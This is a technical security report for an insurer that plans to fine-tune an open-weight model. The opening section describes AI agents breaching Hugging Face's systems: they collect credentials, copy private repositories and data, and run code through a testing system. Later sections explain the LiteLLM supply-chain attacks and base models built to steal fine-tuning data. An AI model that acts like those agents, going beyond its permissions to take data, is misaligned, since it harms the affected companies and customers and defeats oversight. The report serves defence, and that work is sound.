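The total is 17,613 actions, which Hugging Face rounds to 17,600. It includes 4,914 from the two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so it overstates the activity inside the company. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face also corrected the duration to about four and a half days in total, with two and a half inside its systems. The roughly 12,700 actions from 11 July onwards still average about 3.5 a minute over those two and a half days, too fast for a person to follow by reading logs.

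The agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging system. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, and copied part of that data into public repositories. Hugging Face identified customer content in five datasets, but Dubach warns that this number does not measure how far the intrusion reached.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or applications, and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The agents did change one private source repository and propose the change for inclusion, which made the company's automatic testing system run their code, but the change never reached a release. Breached.Company reports that OpenAI, Hugging Face, JFrog, and the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research give consistent accounts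 of the forensic evidence.

Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack. It first tried commercial models, but the vendors' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, where it says such work would usually take days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

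Hugging Face recommends that other organisations prepare such a model before they need it. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but the advice is sensible for the insurer, which would otherwise have to send logs containing customers' details to a vendor during an emergency. Special access to a commercial model is an alternative. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security teams after the breach, but a company can't count on arranging such access during an attack.

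### What carries over to a company's own pipeline

The insurer chooses its datasets, which makes it a harder target in this respect than Hugging Face, whose workers opened whatever a stranger uploaded. Its own letters are low-risk if staff export them as plain text, which cannot refer to other files or contain a template. The danger comes from public datasets that the team mixes in and from contractors' files in more complicated formats. The insurer could reject any dataset that includes reference files, templates or links to external storage, and convert the rest to a simple format before training.

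A company's own loader may have the same weaknesses if it handles the same formats. Hugging Face's fix to its own service does not repair other organisations' loaders. Precautions for model files, such as choosing safetensors, do not help because the attack comes through the data.

The breach also shows how much an agent's reach depends on permissions. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a node that let it read only that node and its container. Its requests to list other parts of the cluster or read secrets were denied. A different agent got much further because the worker's service account could read the secret for the access-management tool, a permission that should not be needed to display rows of a dataset. The insurer should check what its own data-cleaning job can read, since such jobs often inherit the permissions of the engineer who set them up.

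### Two compromises of the LiteLLM library

A company that avoids every suspicious dataset can still run malicious code from a library it trusts. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that sends requests to models from many suppliers through one interface. The insurer's team might use LiteLLM to call a second model that scores draft letters, or install it unknowingly because another tool depends on it.

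| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How they were published | Uploaded directly with stolen access | Built and signed by LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker images | Clean | Infected for about 2 hours 40 minutes |

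The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner. On 19 March, attackers changed the version labels of Trivy's public build tool to point to a malicious release, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, which exposed a token for publishing on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The attackers used the token five days later.

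The malicious code in LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code ran when a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how version 1.82.8 also installed a file that Python runs whenever it starts. On a machine with this version, the insurer's data-cleaning script would have triggered the theft even if it never used LiteLLM.

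A mistake in the malware helped expose it. The malicious code started a new Python process, which ran the startup file again and started another, until one engineer's computer ran out of memory. The engineer traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding. Without this fault, the malware might have stayed available for longer.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI ran the service and took the packages down. A team that searched only the log entries from the first 40 minutes could have missed an infection.

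PyPI also estimated that roughly 46% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning they fetched the newest version automatically. LiteLLM normally had about 1,700 installations a minute, or some 258,000 over the period of the attack, and the malicious versions were downloaded 119,000 times. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the software with everything it needs, were not affected because the image used pinned versions.

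Later estimates are much larger. Corgea (2026), a security company, cites an August reconstruction that linked the March versions to roughly 434,000 automated build pipelines in more than 2,500 organisations. This is well above PyPI's download count, which does not include installs from companies' own stored copies. The figure measures exposure and does not show that attackers stole something from every pipeline.

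The October attack started with a key that LiteLLM staff had accidentally published in May. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that it was the master key to an internal tool for AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake and removed the file, but never revoked the key. On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and take a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's code repositories.

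LiteLLM normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the restriction anyway.

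LiteLLM's release system then built, signed and published the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have protected users. The attack also reached the Docker images that had been safe in March. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that popular labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were unaffected.

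Like version 1.82.8, the October version ran its malicious code whenever Python started. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that it also installed a program to give the attacker continued access, so removing LiteLLM might not have been enough to clean a machine. Martin reports that the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. The number of victims is unknown because no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October and the download count includes automated installations.

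Attackers have compromised other packages besides LiteLLM. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official library for calling Mistral's models, according to LiteLLM's security notices.

### Flaws in package mirrors and model gateways

Training jobs also depend on servers that a company runs itself. Some divide a job between machines, as Ray does, or record its results, as MLflow does. Others store packages or pass requests to models. Many jobs may share one server, so a flaw in it can expose them all.

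Artifactory, made by JFrog, keeps internal copies of packages and container images. OpenAI used it for its research environment, where many jobs shared a credential. In June 2026, agents turned this ordinary credential into an administrator's by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory renewed access tokens. In July, they exploited another flaw (CVE-2026-66384) to store their own container image under the name of a trusted one. A job that later requested the trusted image could have run theirs instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any job did.

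An attacker who compromises an internal mirror can therefore reach every training job. The insurer should give each job its own read-only credential and request images by cryptographic hash instead of by name, so that a substituted image fails the check. It also needs to keep the mirror's software up to date. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

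LiteLLM can also run as a gateway (LiteLLM Proxy) that handles all of a company's requests to outside models. Its database can hold the company's access keys for each supplier. In 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, which let attackers insert database commands into a request (CVE-2026-42208). It also fixed a critical flaw that let callers bypass authentication, but only on installations with an optional login method switched on (CVE-2026-35030).

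These fixes show the risk of pinning a version and never revisiting it. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a verified later release. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malware but contained the database flaw, which LiteLLM did not fix until version 1.83.7. A team that pinned its version in March and never updated it would still have the flaw.

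### Controls and the steps they would have stopped

The insurer's most useful change would be to open outside datasets on a temporary worker that holds no credentials. A separate service can copy the dataset in, collect the cleaned output and delete the worker. With this setup, the HDF5 file in the Hugging Face breach would have exposed only harmless settings. The worker also needs to be blocked from the cloud's metadata service, which gives temporary credentials to programs running on a machine. The agents at Hugging Face obtained credentials from this service, and the October LiteLLM malware tried to. Malicious code can still run on an isolated worker and read the dataset there, so claim letters should not be on the same worker.

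Blocking outbound traffic would have cut off the agents' control program, which fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. Blocking only uploads to Hugging Face would have kept the results in but still let commands through. Restricting workers to an approved internal mirror blocks both. That restriction would also have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending secrets to its lookalike addresses, whereas a blocklist would have failed until someone added those addresses. Outbound rules would not have prevented the HDF5 leak at Hugging Face, because the stolen files left through the service's normal replies.

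Pinned dependencies would have kept both malicious LiteLLM releases off the training machine unless someone upgraded during the few hours they were available. PyPI recommends a lock file that records a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies. A list of version numbers alone does not verify the packages' contents. PyPI also recommends refusing packages newer than a set age, such as three days. A three-day wait would have blocked all three malicious versions, since PyPI removed each within hours. The company needs an exception for urgent security fixes, and the wait helps only if someone else finds the malware before it ends.

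Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen credential is useful. LiteLLM's publishing token was still valid five days after the attack on Trivy, and its master key still worked after 136 days. Tokens that expired within an hour would probably have prevented both uses. LiteLLM adopted PyPI's short-lived publishing tokens after March, but they did not prevent the October attack because the attacker controlled the release system that used them. Short lifetimes also give little protection against AI agents that can use a credential within seconds, so each token needs narrow permissions as well. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends monitoring the accounts that programs use, since the Hugging Face breach relied heavily on exposed service credentials.

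Separate accounts for data preparation and training would limit an intruder's movement between the two stages. The insurer's preparation account could read exported letters and write a cleaned dataset. Its training account could read only that dataset and the approved base model, and write checkpoints. Neither account could access the live claims system or the other's credentials. An intruder on the preparation worker could still steal or alter letters, but could not copy the tuned model or use the training hardware. At Hugging Face, a similar separation between the dataset workers and the access-management tool would have blocked the intruder's move into other clusters at midnight.

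These measures also make it easier to recover from an attack. LiteLLM told users of the October version to replace every password and key that the infected computer could reach. An insurer that runs everything under one engineer's account might have to replace credentials across the company, and the attacker could use any key it missed to get back in months later. With separate accounts and expiring tokens, staff would have few enough credentials to replace them all and confirm that the old ones no longer worked.

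## How internal data can leak from the fine-tuned model

Private text can leak through the fine-tuned model even if nobody breaks into the machine that trained it. Fine-tuning can make some passages from the insurer's letters so probable that the model reproduces them word for word. Anyone who can send prompts to the model, or who obtains a copy of its weights, may be able to recover customers' details.

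### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model memorises training text when it stores the text in its weights in a form that someone can recover. Recovering the text is called extraction. Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving the model the start of a training example and checking whether it continues with the original words. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) used openings of 12, 16 or 20 tokens and counted a text as memorised if the model reproduced the next 20 tokens exactly while always choosing its most probable token.

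An attacker could do the same to the insurer by typing the opening of a standard letter with a real person's name and seeing which policy number the model produces. Because the model can produce a plausible but false number for anyone, the attacker also needs a way to tell real training text from invented text.

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker must already have a candidate text, but confirming that it was in the set can still cause harm. If the candidate is a letter about a named person's back injury, a positive result suggests that the person made a claim about the injury.

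The usual method compares the tuned model with its base model. Both assign a high probability to text that is simply easy to predict, whereas training text becomes more probable mainly in the tuned model. This comparison is easy to make against an open-weight model because anyone can download the base. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, refined the method by looking only at tokens that the tuned model fails to guess. For each one they calculate

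δ = log p_tuned − log p_base

where p is the probability of the correct token. They then divide the sum of the rises in δ by the sum of the falls. Training pushes hardest on tokens the model gets wrong, so a text it was trained on shows more rises than falls.

Researchers judge these attacks by the share of training texts each identifies (true positives) while wrongly flagging only 1% or 0.1% of other texts (false positives). The table shows Ilić and colleagues' results for models trained on 10,000 news extracts.

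| Model | Tuning | Identified at 1% false positives | Identified at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

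False positives matter because most of the texts an attacker tests were usually not in the training data. If an attacker tests 1,000 letters, of which 10 were in the training data, a threshold with 0.1% false positives against the fully tuned Llama-2 would flag all or nearly all of the 10 training letters and about one other. The attacker could trust almost every result. Against the LoRA version, a threshold with 1% false positives would flag about two training letters and 10 others. An average score hides this difference, because the attack on the LoRA version still ranks a random training text above a random other text 84% of the time, which makes the attack sound much more dangerous than it is.

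### What makes a model memorise more

How often data is repeated in the training set has a large effect on whether it leaks. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four small models, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. They trained the models with LoRA for three passes, then prompted them with the text that came before each address or number. The table shows how often the models correctly produced the address or number that followed.

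| Copies in the data | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-1B | VaultGemma-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Each of the insurer's letters may be unique, but a customer in a long dispute could receive ten with the same phone number. The risk is probably somewhat lower than the table suggests, because Noor and colleagues also repeated the surrounding text, whereas the ten letters would differ.

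Training settings matter at least as much as the choice of model, so the insurer would be mistaken to choose Gemma-3 or VaultGemma as the safer base because of the table. In a second set of runs, Noor and colleagues chose the training settings that gave each model the best task performance. When planted values appeared ten times in the training data, they extracted 93.6% of them from Gemma-3 and 95.8% from VaultGemma. From Gemma-3, they also extracted 29.8% of the values that appeared only once, though this figure varied widely between runs.

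More passes over the data also increase leakage. In a fully fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, Ilić and colleagues identified 54.1% of training texts after one pass and 90.2% after three, at a 1% false-positive rate. Slack and Al Moubayed found that much of the memorisation happened before the model reached its best score on held-out data. Teams commonly stop training at that point, which is too late to prevent this memorisation.

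Larger models memorise more of their fine-tuning data. When Slack and Al Moubayed tuned models on up to 5,000 examples, the share memorised rose from 12.2% in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to 21.8% in one with 12 billion. For Llama 3, it rose from 18.0% with 8 billion parameters, the size the insurer plans to use, to 25.7% with 70 billion. Medical phrases were among the most often memorised and financial ones among the least, which is a concern for the insurer because its letters describe injuries.

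The evidence on whether adapters reduce leakage appears contradictory. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained GPT-2 models on scientific papers and generated 1,000 texts from each model. When the training data contained 20 copies of every paper, more than half of the texts from a fully tuned model paraphrased that data. Models tuned with LoRA copied almost nothing, whatever their size or the number of copies. Yet Noor and colleagues, who also used LoRA, extracted 94.7% of the planted values from Llama-3.2-1B with 20 copies.

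The attackers' knowledge probably explains most of this difference. Wang and Li let the model generate text freely, while Noor and colleagues gave it the exact words that preceded the secret. Noor's team had also trained their models to output personal details, which may have made extraction easier. Their test is closer to the insurer's situation, because claim letters follow templates and every customer who has received one knows the wording.

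LoRA still reduces leakage, but Ilić and colleagues' results suggest it protects larger models less. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) also found memorisation increases with the adapter's rank before levelling off. A team that raises the rank to improve its letters may therefore lose some of the protection.

The insurer can't estimate its own risk from these figures, because results depend heavily on the data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that one older attack on Llama-3.2-3B identified 41.2% of the training examples from one medical dataset and 2.4% from another, at a 1% false-positive rate. Membership scores also don't reliably predict which records an attacker can extract. Noor and colleagues tested a recent score for this purpose and found it did little better than chance.

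### Base models built to steal training data

A malicious publisher can prepare a base model so that it captures the data someone later uses to fine-tune it. Customers who fine-tune a vendor's closed model also have to trust the vendor, but they already send it their training data. With open weights, the attack gives the publisher data that the customer meant to keep in-house.

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how to make the weights record individual training examples. They set up some of the model's units as traps. Each trap computes

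h = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the input, and w and b are weights chosen by the attacker. The attacker sets them so that very few inputs make h positive. When one does, a training step changes w by −η(∂L/∂h)x and b by −η(∂L/∂h), where L is the model's error and η the learning rate. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the private input. The same step also pushes the unit's output below zero for later inputs, so the rest of the training does not overwrite the captured example.

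Feng and Tramèr planted traps in the weights of pretrained models to capture the data later used for fine-tuning. They recovered near-perfect copies of questions from BERT, an older language model, and recognisable photographs from an image model. The attacker had to read the tuned weights, and the victim had to train the whole model. LoRA leaves the base weights unchanged, so this kind of trap should capture nothing, although Feng and Tramèr did not test this. In another version of the attack, an attacker who could only send queries could tell with certainty whether a particular example had been in the training data.

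In a separate paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) altered base models to make membership inference more precise. They suggest checking downloads against the publisher's checksums, but this does not help if the publisher is the attacker.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more practical attack. The attacker publishes the base model and later needs only to send prompts to the fine-tuned version. Before release, the attacker trains the model to repeat requests from its training data when given a secret instruction. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat requests from the victim's data instead.

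The tests used Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which the victim fine-tuned for five passes on 5,000 general or financial examples. Without knowing anything about the dataset, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the victim's requests word for word. An attacker who knew how every request began recovered up to 94.9%. The altered models did about as well as normal ones on general benchmarks, or slightly better, so those benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

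Zhang and colleagues also varied the victim's choices. The table gives the average match for Qwen2.5-7B between the model's output and the closest training request. A score of 100 would mean that every output was a perfect copy.

| Base model and the victim's choices | Average match |
|---|---|
| Normal base model | 13.4 |
| Altered base model | 29.8 |
| Altered, tuned with LoRA | 30.6 |
| Altered, compressed to 8 bits after tuning | 30.2 |
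| Altered, trained only on the replies | 5.2 |

Training only on the replies defeated the attack, because the model no longer learned to reproduce the requests. The version of TRL (Hugging Face's fine-tuning library) that Zhang and colleagues used trained on every token by default, though many teams believe they already train only on replies. The insurer should check this setting, since its requests contain the facts of each claim. Training only on replies does not protect the replies themselves, which here are the letters. Zhang and colleagues did not try to extract replies.

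Other defences were weaker, and more training passes made the attack work better. Asking for the training data in different words exposed some altered models, but not one whose secret instruction was a nonsense string. A plain request extracted 6.2% of the requests from that model, while the nonsense string extracted 35.9%.

The attack requires many queries, a practical weakness that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. In their realistic tests, the attacker collected 2,000 replies for each of up to 300 possible opening words, or as many as 600,000 in total. An insurer that limits requests per user and watches for near-identical prompts would have a good chance of noticing. If only claims handlers can use the model, an outside publisher cannot send it prompts.

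### One model for readers with different permissions

Fine-tuning can also expose data to people inside the organisation who are not allowed to see it. The insurer's claims system controls who may open each file. Motor handlers see motor claims, the injury team sees medical details, and only a few investigators see suspected fraud. Training on all 40,000 letters produces one model with no record of these permissions, and everyone uses the same weights. A motor handler who types the opening of an injury letter could receive a colleague's diagnosis, and so could a member of the public if the insurer connects the model to its website.

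Instructing the model to keep injury details from motor handlers does not replace access control. The weights do not record which letter each fact came from, so the model cannot reliably determine which facts a user may see.

Retrieval-augmented generation avoids this problem because the documents stay outside the weights. The search software can check a handler's permissions for every request and give the model only files that the handler may open. If the insurer withdraws someone's access or deletes a file, the change takes effect at the next search, and the insurer can log which files the model received. The search index must copy the claims system's permissions correctly, and retrieved text may remain in prompt logs, but these are familiar problems that staff can fix without retraining the model.

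The insurer could fine-tune the model on letters with invented names and details to teach it the company's style, and use retrieval to supply the facts of the current claim.

If the private content has to be in the weights, the insurer can train a separate adapter for each access group. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which links each access level to its own LoRA adapters and selects or combines them when a user sends a request. The serving software must choose the adapters based on the user's login, not on anything in the prompt.

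Three adapters of about 17 megabytes take up little storage, but the team has to train and test each one. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that computing and maintenance costs grow with the number of roles. Separate adapters also cannot reproduce restrictions on single files. If only two people may read a letter about a claim made by one of the insurer's own directors, that letter should stay out of the injury team's training data.

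### Checkpoints and adapters as copies of the data

Anyone who steals the insurer's adapter has the complete tuned model, because the base model is public. The thief can then send unlimited, unfiltered prompts without appearing in the insurer's logs. The thief can also read the exact probability of every token, which Ilić and colleagues' attack requires and a chat page would not normally show. Feng and Tramèr's traps also become usable if the insurer trained all the weights.

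The insurer should therefore give checkpoints and adapters the same access restrictions, encryption and deletion dates as the letters. This includes early checkpoints, since Ilić and colleagues could identify more than half of the training texts after a single pass. Training jobs often save many checkpoints, and backup software copies them again. Deleting all but the chosen version after testing takes little effort and removes most of these copies.

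A competitor that obtained a stolen adapter would also benefit from the insurer's 40,000 edited letters without paying for them. Staff who want to share an adapter publicly should treat doing so as publishing some of the letters.

### Cleaning the data and training less

Removing names, policy numbers and phone numbers before training is the obvious first defence, because a model cannot memorise identifiers that are not in its training data. However, software misses some identifiers, and the rest of a letter can still identify someone, for example by mentioning "the headteacher injured at the village fair".

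*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) tested the effect of removing direct identifiers by planting records in the training data up to 64 times. At high levels of repetition, models trained on records without direct identifiers predicted those records about as well as models trained on the originals. A model can therefore still memorise the text around a missing name. The paper measured how predictable the text was, not whether anyone could extract it, so the result does not show that masking is useless.

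In the same tests, having another model rewrite each record to protect privacy worked better. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) also proposes rewriting the data before training while keeping the useful content. The first study used GPT-5.5, a closed model, and sending it the letters would go against the insurer's decision to keep them in-house. A local open-weight model could rewrite them instead, but staff would have to check that it had not changed the facts.

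Deduplication removes repeated sequences from the training data. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes research in which retraining models on deduplicated data substantially reduced privacy attacks. Ordinary deduplication would not help a customer who has ten different letters. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) adapts the idea to emails by deleting headers that contain a repeated address and keeping the message. The insurer could instead limit each customer to two letters. In Noor and colleagues' main test on Gemma-2-2B, reducing the number of copies from ten to two cut extraction from 88.1% to 9.1%. The limit would leave fewer examples of long disputes, which may be the letters that handlers most want help with.

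Training for fewer passes takes no extra computing time but can reduce quality. Slack and Al Moubayed stopped training when the model began to reproduce short runs of words from its training data. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this cut memorisation from 18.0% to 8.1% but left task performance 8.7 points below the best they achieved. Penalising the model during training for excessive confidence in such phrases worked better. It cut memorisation to 5.4% and lowered performance by 4.5 points, but it required running the base model alongside the one being trained.

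### Differentially private training

None of these measures guarantees a limit on what the model reveals about one record. Differential privacy does. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This limits how much an attacker who studies the model can learn about whether the record was in the training data. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. The maximum multiplier is about 2.7 at ε = 1, about 148 at ε = 5, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8.

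The standard method, DP-SGD, changes each training step in two ways. It first limits, or clips, the gradient gᵢ of every example to a maximum length C:

ḡᵢ = gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

The training software then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and uses the result to update the weights. Clipping limits how much any one letter can change the weights, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The software calculates ε from the amount of noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps.

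Noor and colleagues trained their four models with differential privacy (ε = 5, δ = 0.00001). In 9,600 attempts, they extracted none of the planted values, even those with 50 copies in the training data. Clipping gradients without adding noise delayed extraction in two models, but in Gemma-3 it raised the extraction rate at 50 copies from 61.7% to 83.3%.

The protection reduced accuracy on both general tasks tested: sorting news by topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing would score about 33% on the second task.

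| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence inference, ordinary training | Sentence inference, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Better settings in the second set of runs reduced the loss in performance, and Gemma-2-2B's score on sentence inference fell only from 87.2% to 79.2%. A third task is more relevant to the insurer because the model had to copy personal details correctly from a passage. In those runs, Gemma-2-2B's rate of perfect answers fell from 97.7% to 86.3%, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 94.6% to 45.9%. A wrong policy number in a letter is worse than clumsy wording, so the insurer would have to measure how accurately its model copies such details before adopting the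 method.

Zhang and colleagues found that DP-SGD also stopped their data-stealing attack, but the model's accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Training took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. A model that has learned so little from its training data has little to leak, so this is weak evidence that the method can protect a useful model.

The guarantee also normally covers one training example, not one person. For a customer with ten letters, a guarantee of ε = 5 per letter weakens to ε = 50, which is practically meaningless. This is why *Generative Data Refinement* warns that differential privacy does not protect facts that appear in many records. Noor and colleagues' success with 50 copies is therefore an encouraging measurement, but the guarantee did not ensure it. To strengthen the guarantee for each customer, the insurer could limit the number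 of letters per customer, or clip each customer's letters as a group, which would need more noise for the same ε.

The protection from differential privacy can also depend on whether the base model is trustworthy. Developers often accept a large privacy budget (ε) because real attacks usually reveal much less than the theoretical maximum. Feng and Tramèr built image models with weights altered so that the actual leakage was almost as large as that maximum. They conclude that budgets such as ε above 8 are unsafe unless the developer trusts the model's publisher.

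### Deleting one person's data

A customer may ask the insurer to delete their data. Staff can remove the customer's letters from the training folder, but no separate part of the weights belongs to that customer. Each letter changed the weights slightly, and every later training step started from those changed weights, so subtracting a letter's own contribution would still leave its effects on the later steps.

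The dependable solution is to delete the letters and retrain from the base model. With LoRA and only 60 million tokens, the insurer could afford to do this on a schedule, perhaps handling all requests together once a month. It would also have to repeat its tests and delete the old adapters, checkpoints and merged models. Training a separate adapter for each access group reduces the work, because only the adapters trained on the customer's letters need replacing. Retrieval is simpler, since deleting the document and its index entry is enough.

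Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to avoid retraining. A team might train it to give neutral answers about the customer, or to assign a lower probability to the customer's letters. This succeeds if the adjusted model is indistinguishable from one that was never trained on the letters, but evaluations of approximate methods for large language models have generally not shown this. They usually show that the model no longer reproduces the text in response to certain prompts, or that a membership score has fallen.

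Neither result shows that the information is gone. Noor and colleagues found that membership scores are poor predictors of what an attacker can extract, and one of Zhang and colleagues' models did not output most of its training requests until it was given the right nonsense string. Further fine-tuning might also bring back text that unlearning had only suppressed. An insurer that relies on unlearning could tell the customer that the model stopped repeating their details in the insurer's tests, but not that the details have been deleted from the model. Whether the law requires more depends partly on whether it treats the model itself as personal data.

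## Checking a model before and after training

An organisation can't see a backdoor or a memorised policy number by reading a model's weights, so it needs other ways to decide whether to trust the model. It may want to know whether the files are the ones the publisher released, what went into making them, or whether the model has hidden behaviour. Checking one of these can leave the others unknown.

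| Question | Checks that help to answer it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the publisher's files? | Hashes and signatures | Whether the publisher's model is safe |
| What went into them? | Bills of materials, signed training records, lineage tracing | Whether the records are true and complete |
| Does the model hide anything? | Behavioural tests, weight comparison, backdoor scanners | Backdoors unlike those the check was designed to find |

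A hub's malware scan looks for dangerous code in the files, so it gives no information about behaviour stored in the weights.

### Hashes and signatures

Changing a single weight in a model changes the file's cryptographic hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. Comparing a file's hash with the one on the publisher's web page will therefore reveal a damaged download or an altered copy from another site. But an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can replace both the file and the hash.

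Model signing ties the hashes to a cryptographic key that the publisher can keep outside that account. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the model's folder.
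2. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds, and stores the result in a separate file, leaving the model files unchanged.
4. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key.

The manifest can cover the configuration and tokeniser files as well as the weights. Verification would then reveal a tampered vocabulary, which a check of the weights alone would miss.

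The user also has to know whose signature to expect. The format accepts company certificates, plain keys, and Sigstore, a service that lets a publisher sign by logging in to an existing account. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to require a particular IBM email address. Without such a requirement, the impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter model could have produced a valid signature with another account.

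IBM released signatures for Granite partly to gather feedback. NVIDIA signs each model version in NGC, its own catalogue, and publishes a certificate for checking the signatures. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as its example. NVIDIA's signature on it shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released, not that they match Meta's original. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the insurer has to rely on the hashes in its own mirror.

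A valid signature on a model proves only that the key holder signed those files. A publisher can knowingly or unknowingly sign a backdoored model, and an attacker who controls the release system can have malicious files signed, as happened with LiteLLM in October 2026.

Fine-tuning creates new files that the publisher's signature does not cover. The insurer can sign its own adapter or merged model after testing and set its serving system to reject anything unsigned. This would stop someone with access to the storage from replacing the tested model with another. If the insurer keeps the adapter separate, staff can still check the base model against the publisher's signature.

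### Bills of materials and signed training records

A bill of materials for AI lists the components of a model. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by Cisco and the company VAIL, suggests recording base models, major datasets, any models that generated training text, licences, and who can update the model after deployment. The insurer's list would also need to include the versions of its training libraries. If researchers later expose a poisoned dataset, staff could search these lists to find every model trained on it.

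A training record describes a particular run. The training system can record the settings and the hashes of the base model, dataset and resulting adapter, then sign the record. An investigator can use it to check whether an adapter came from a particular dataset. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes chains of signed claims that cover a model's origin and each later transformation, with users deciding which claims to trust.

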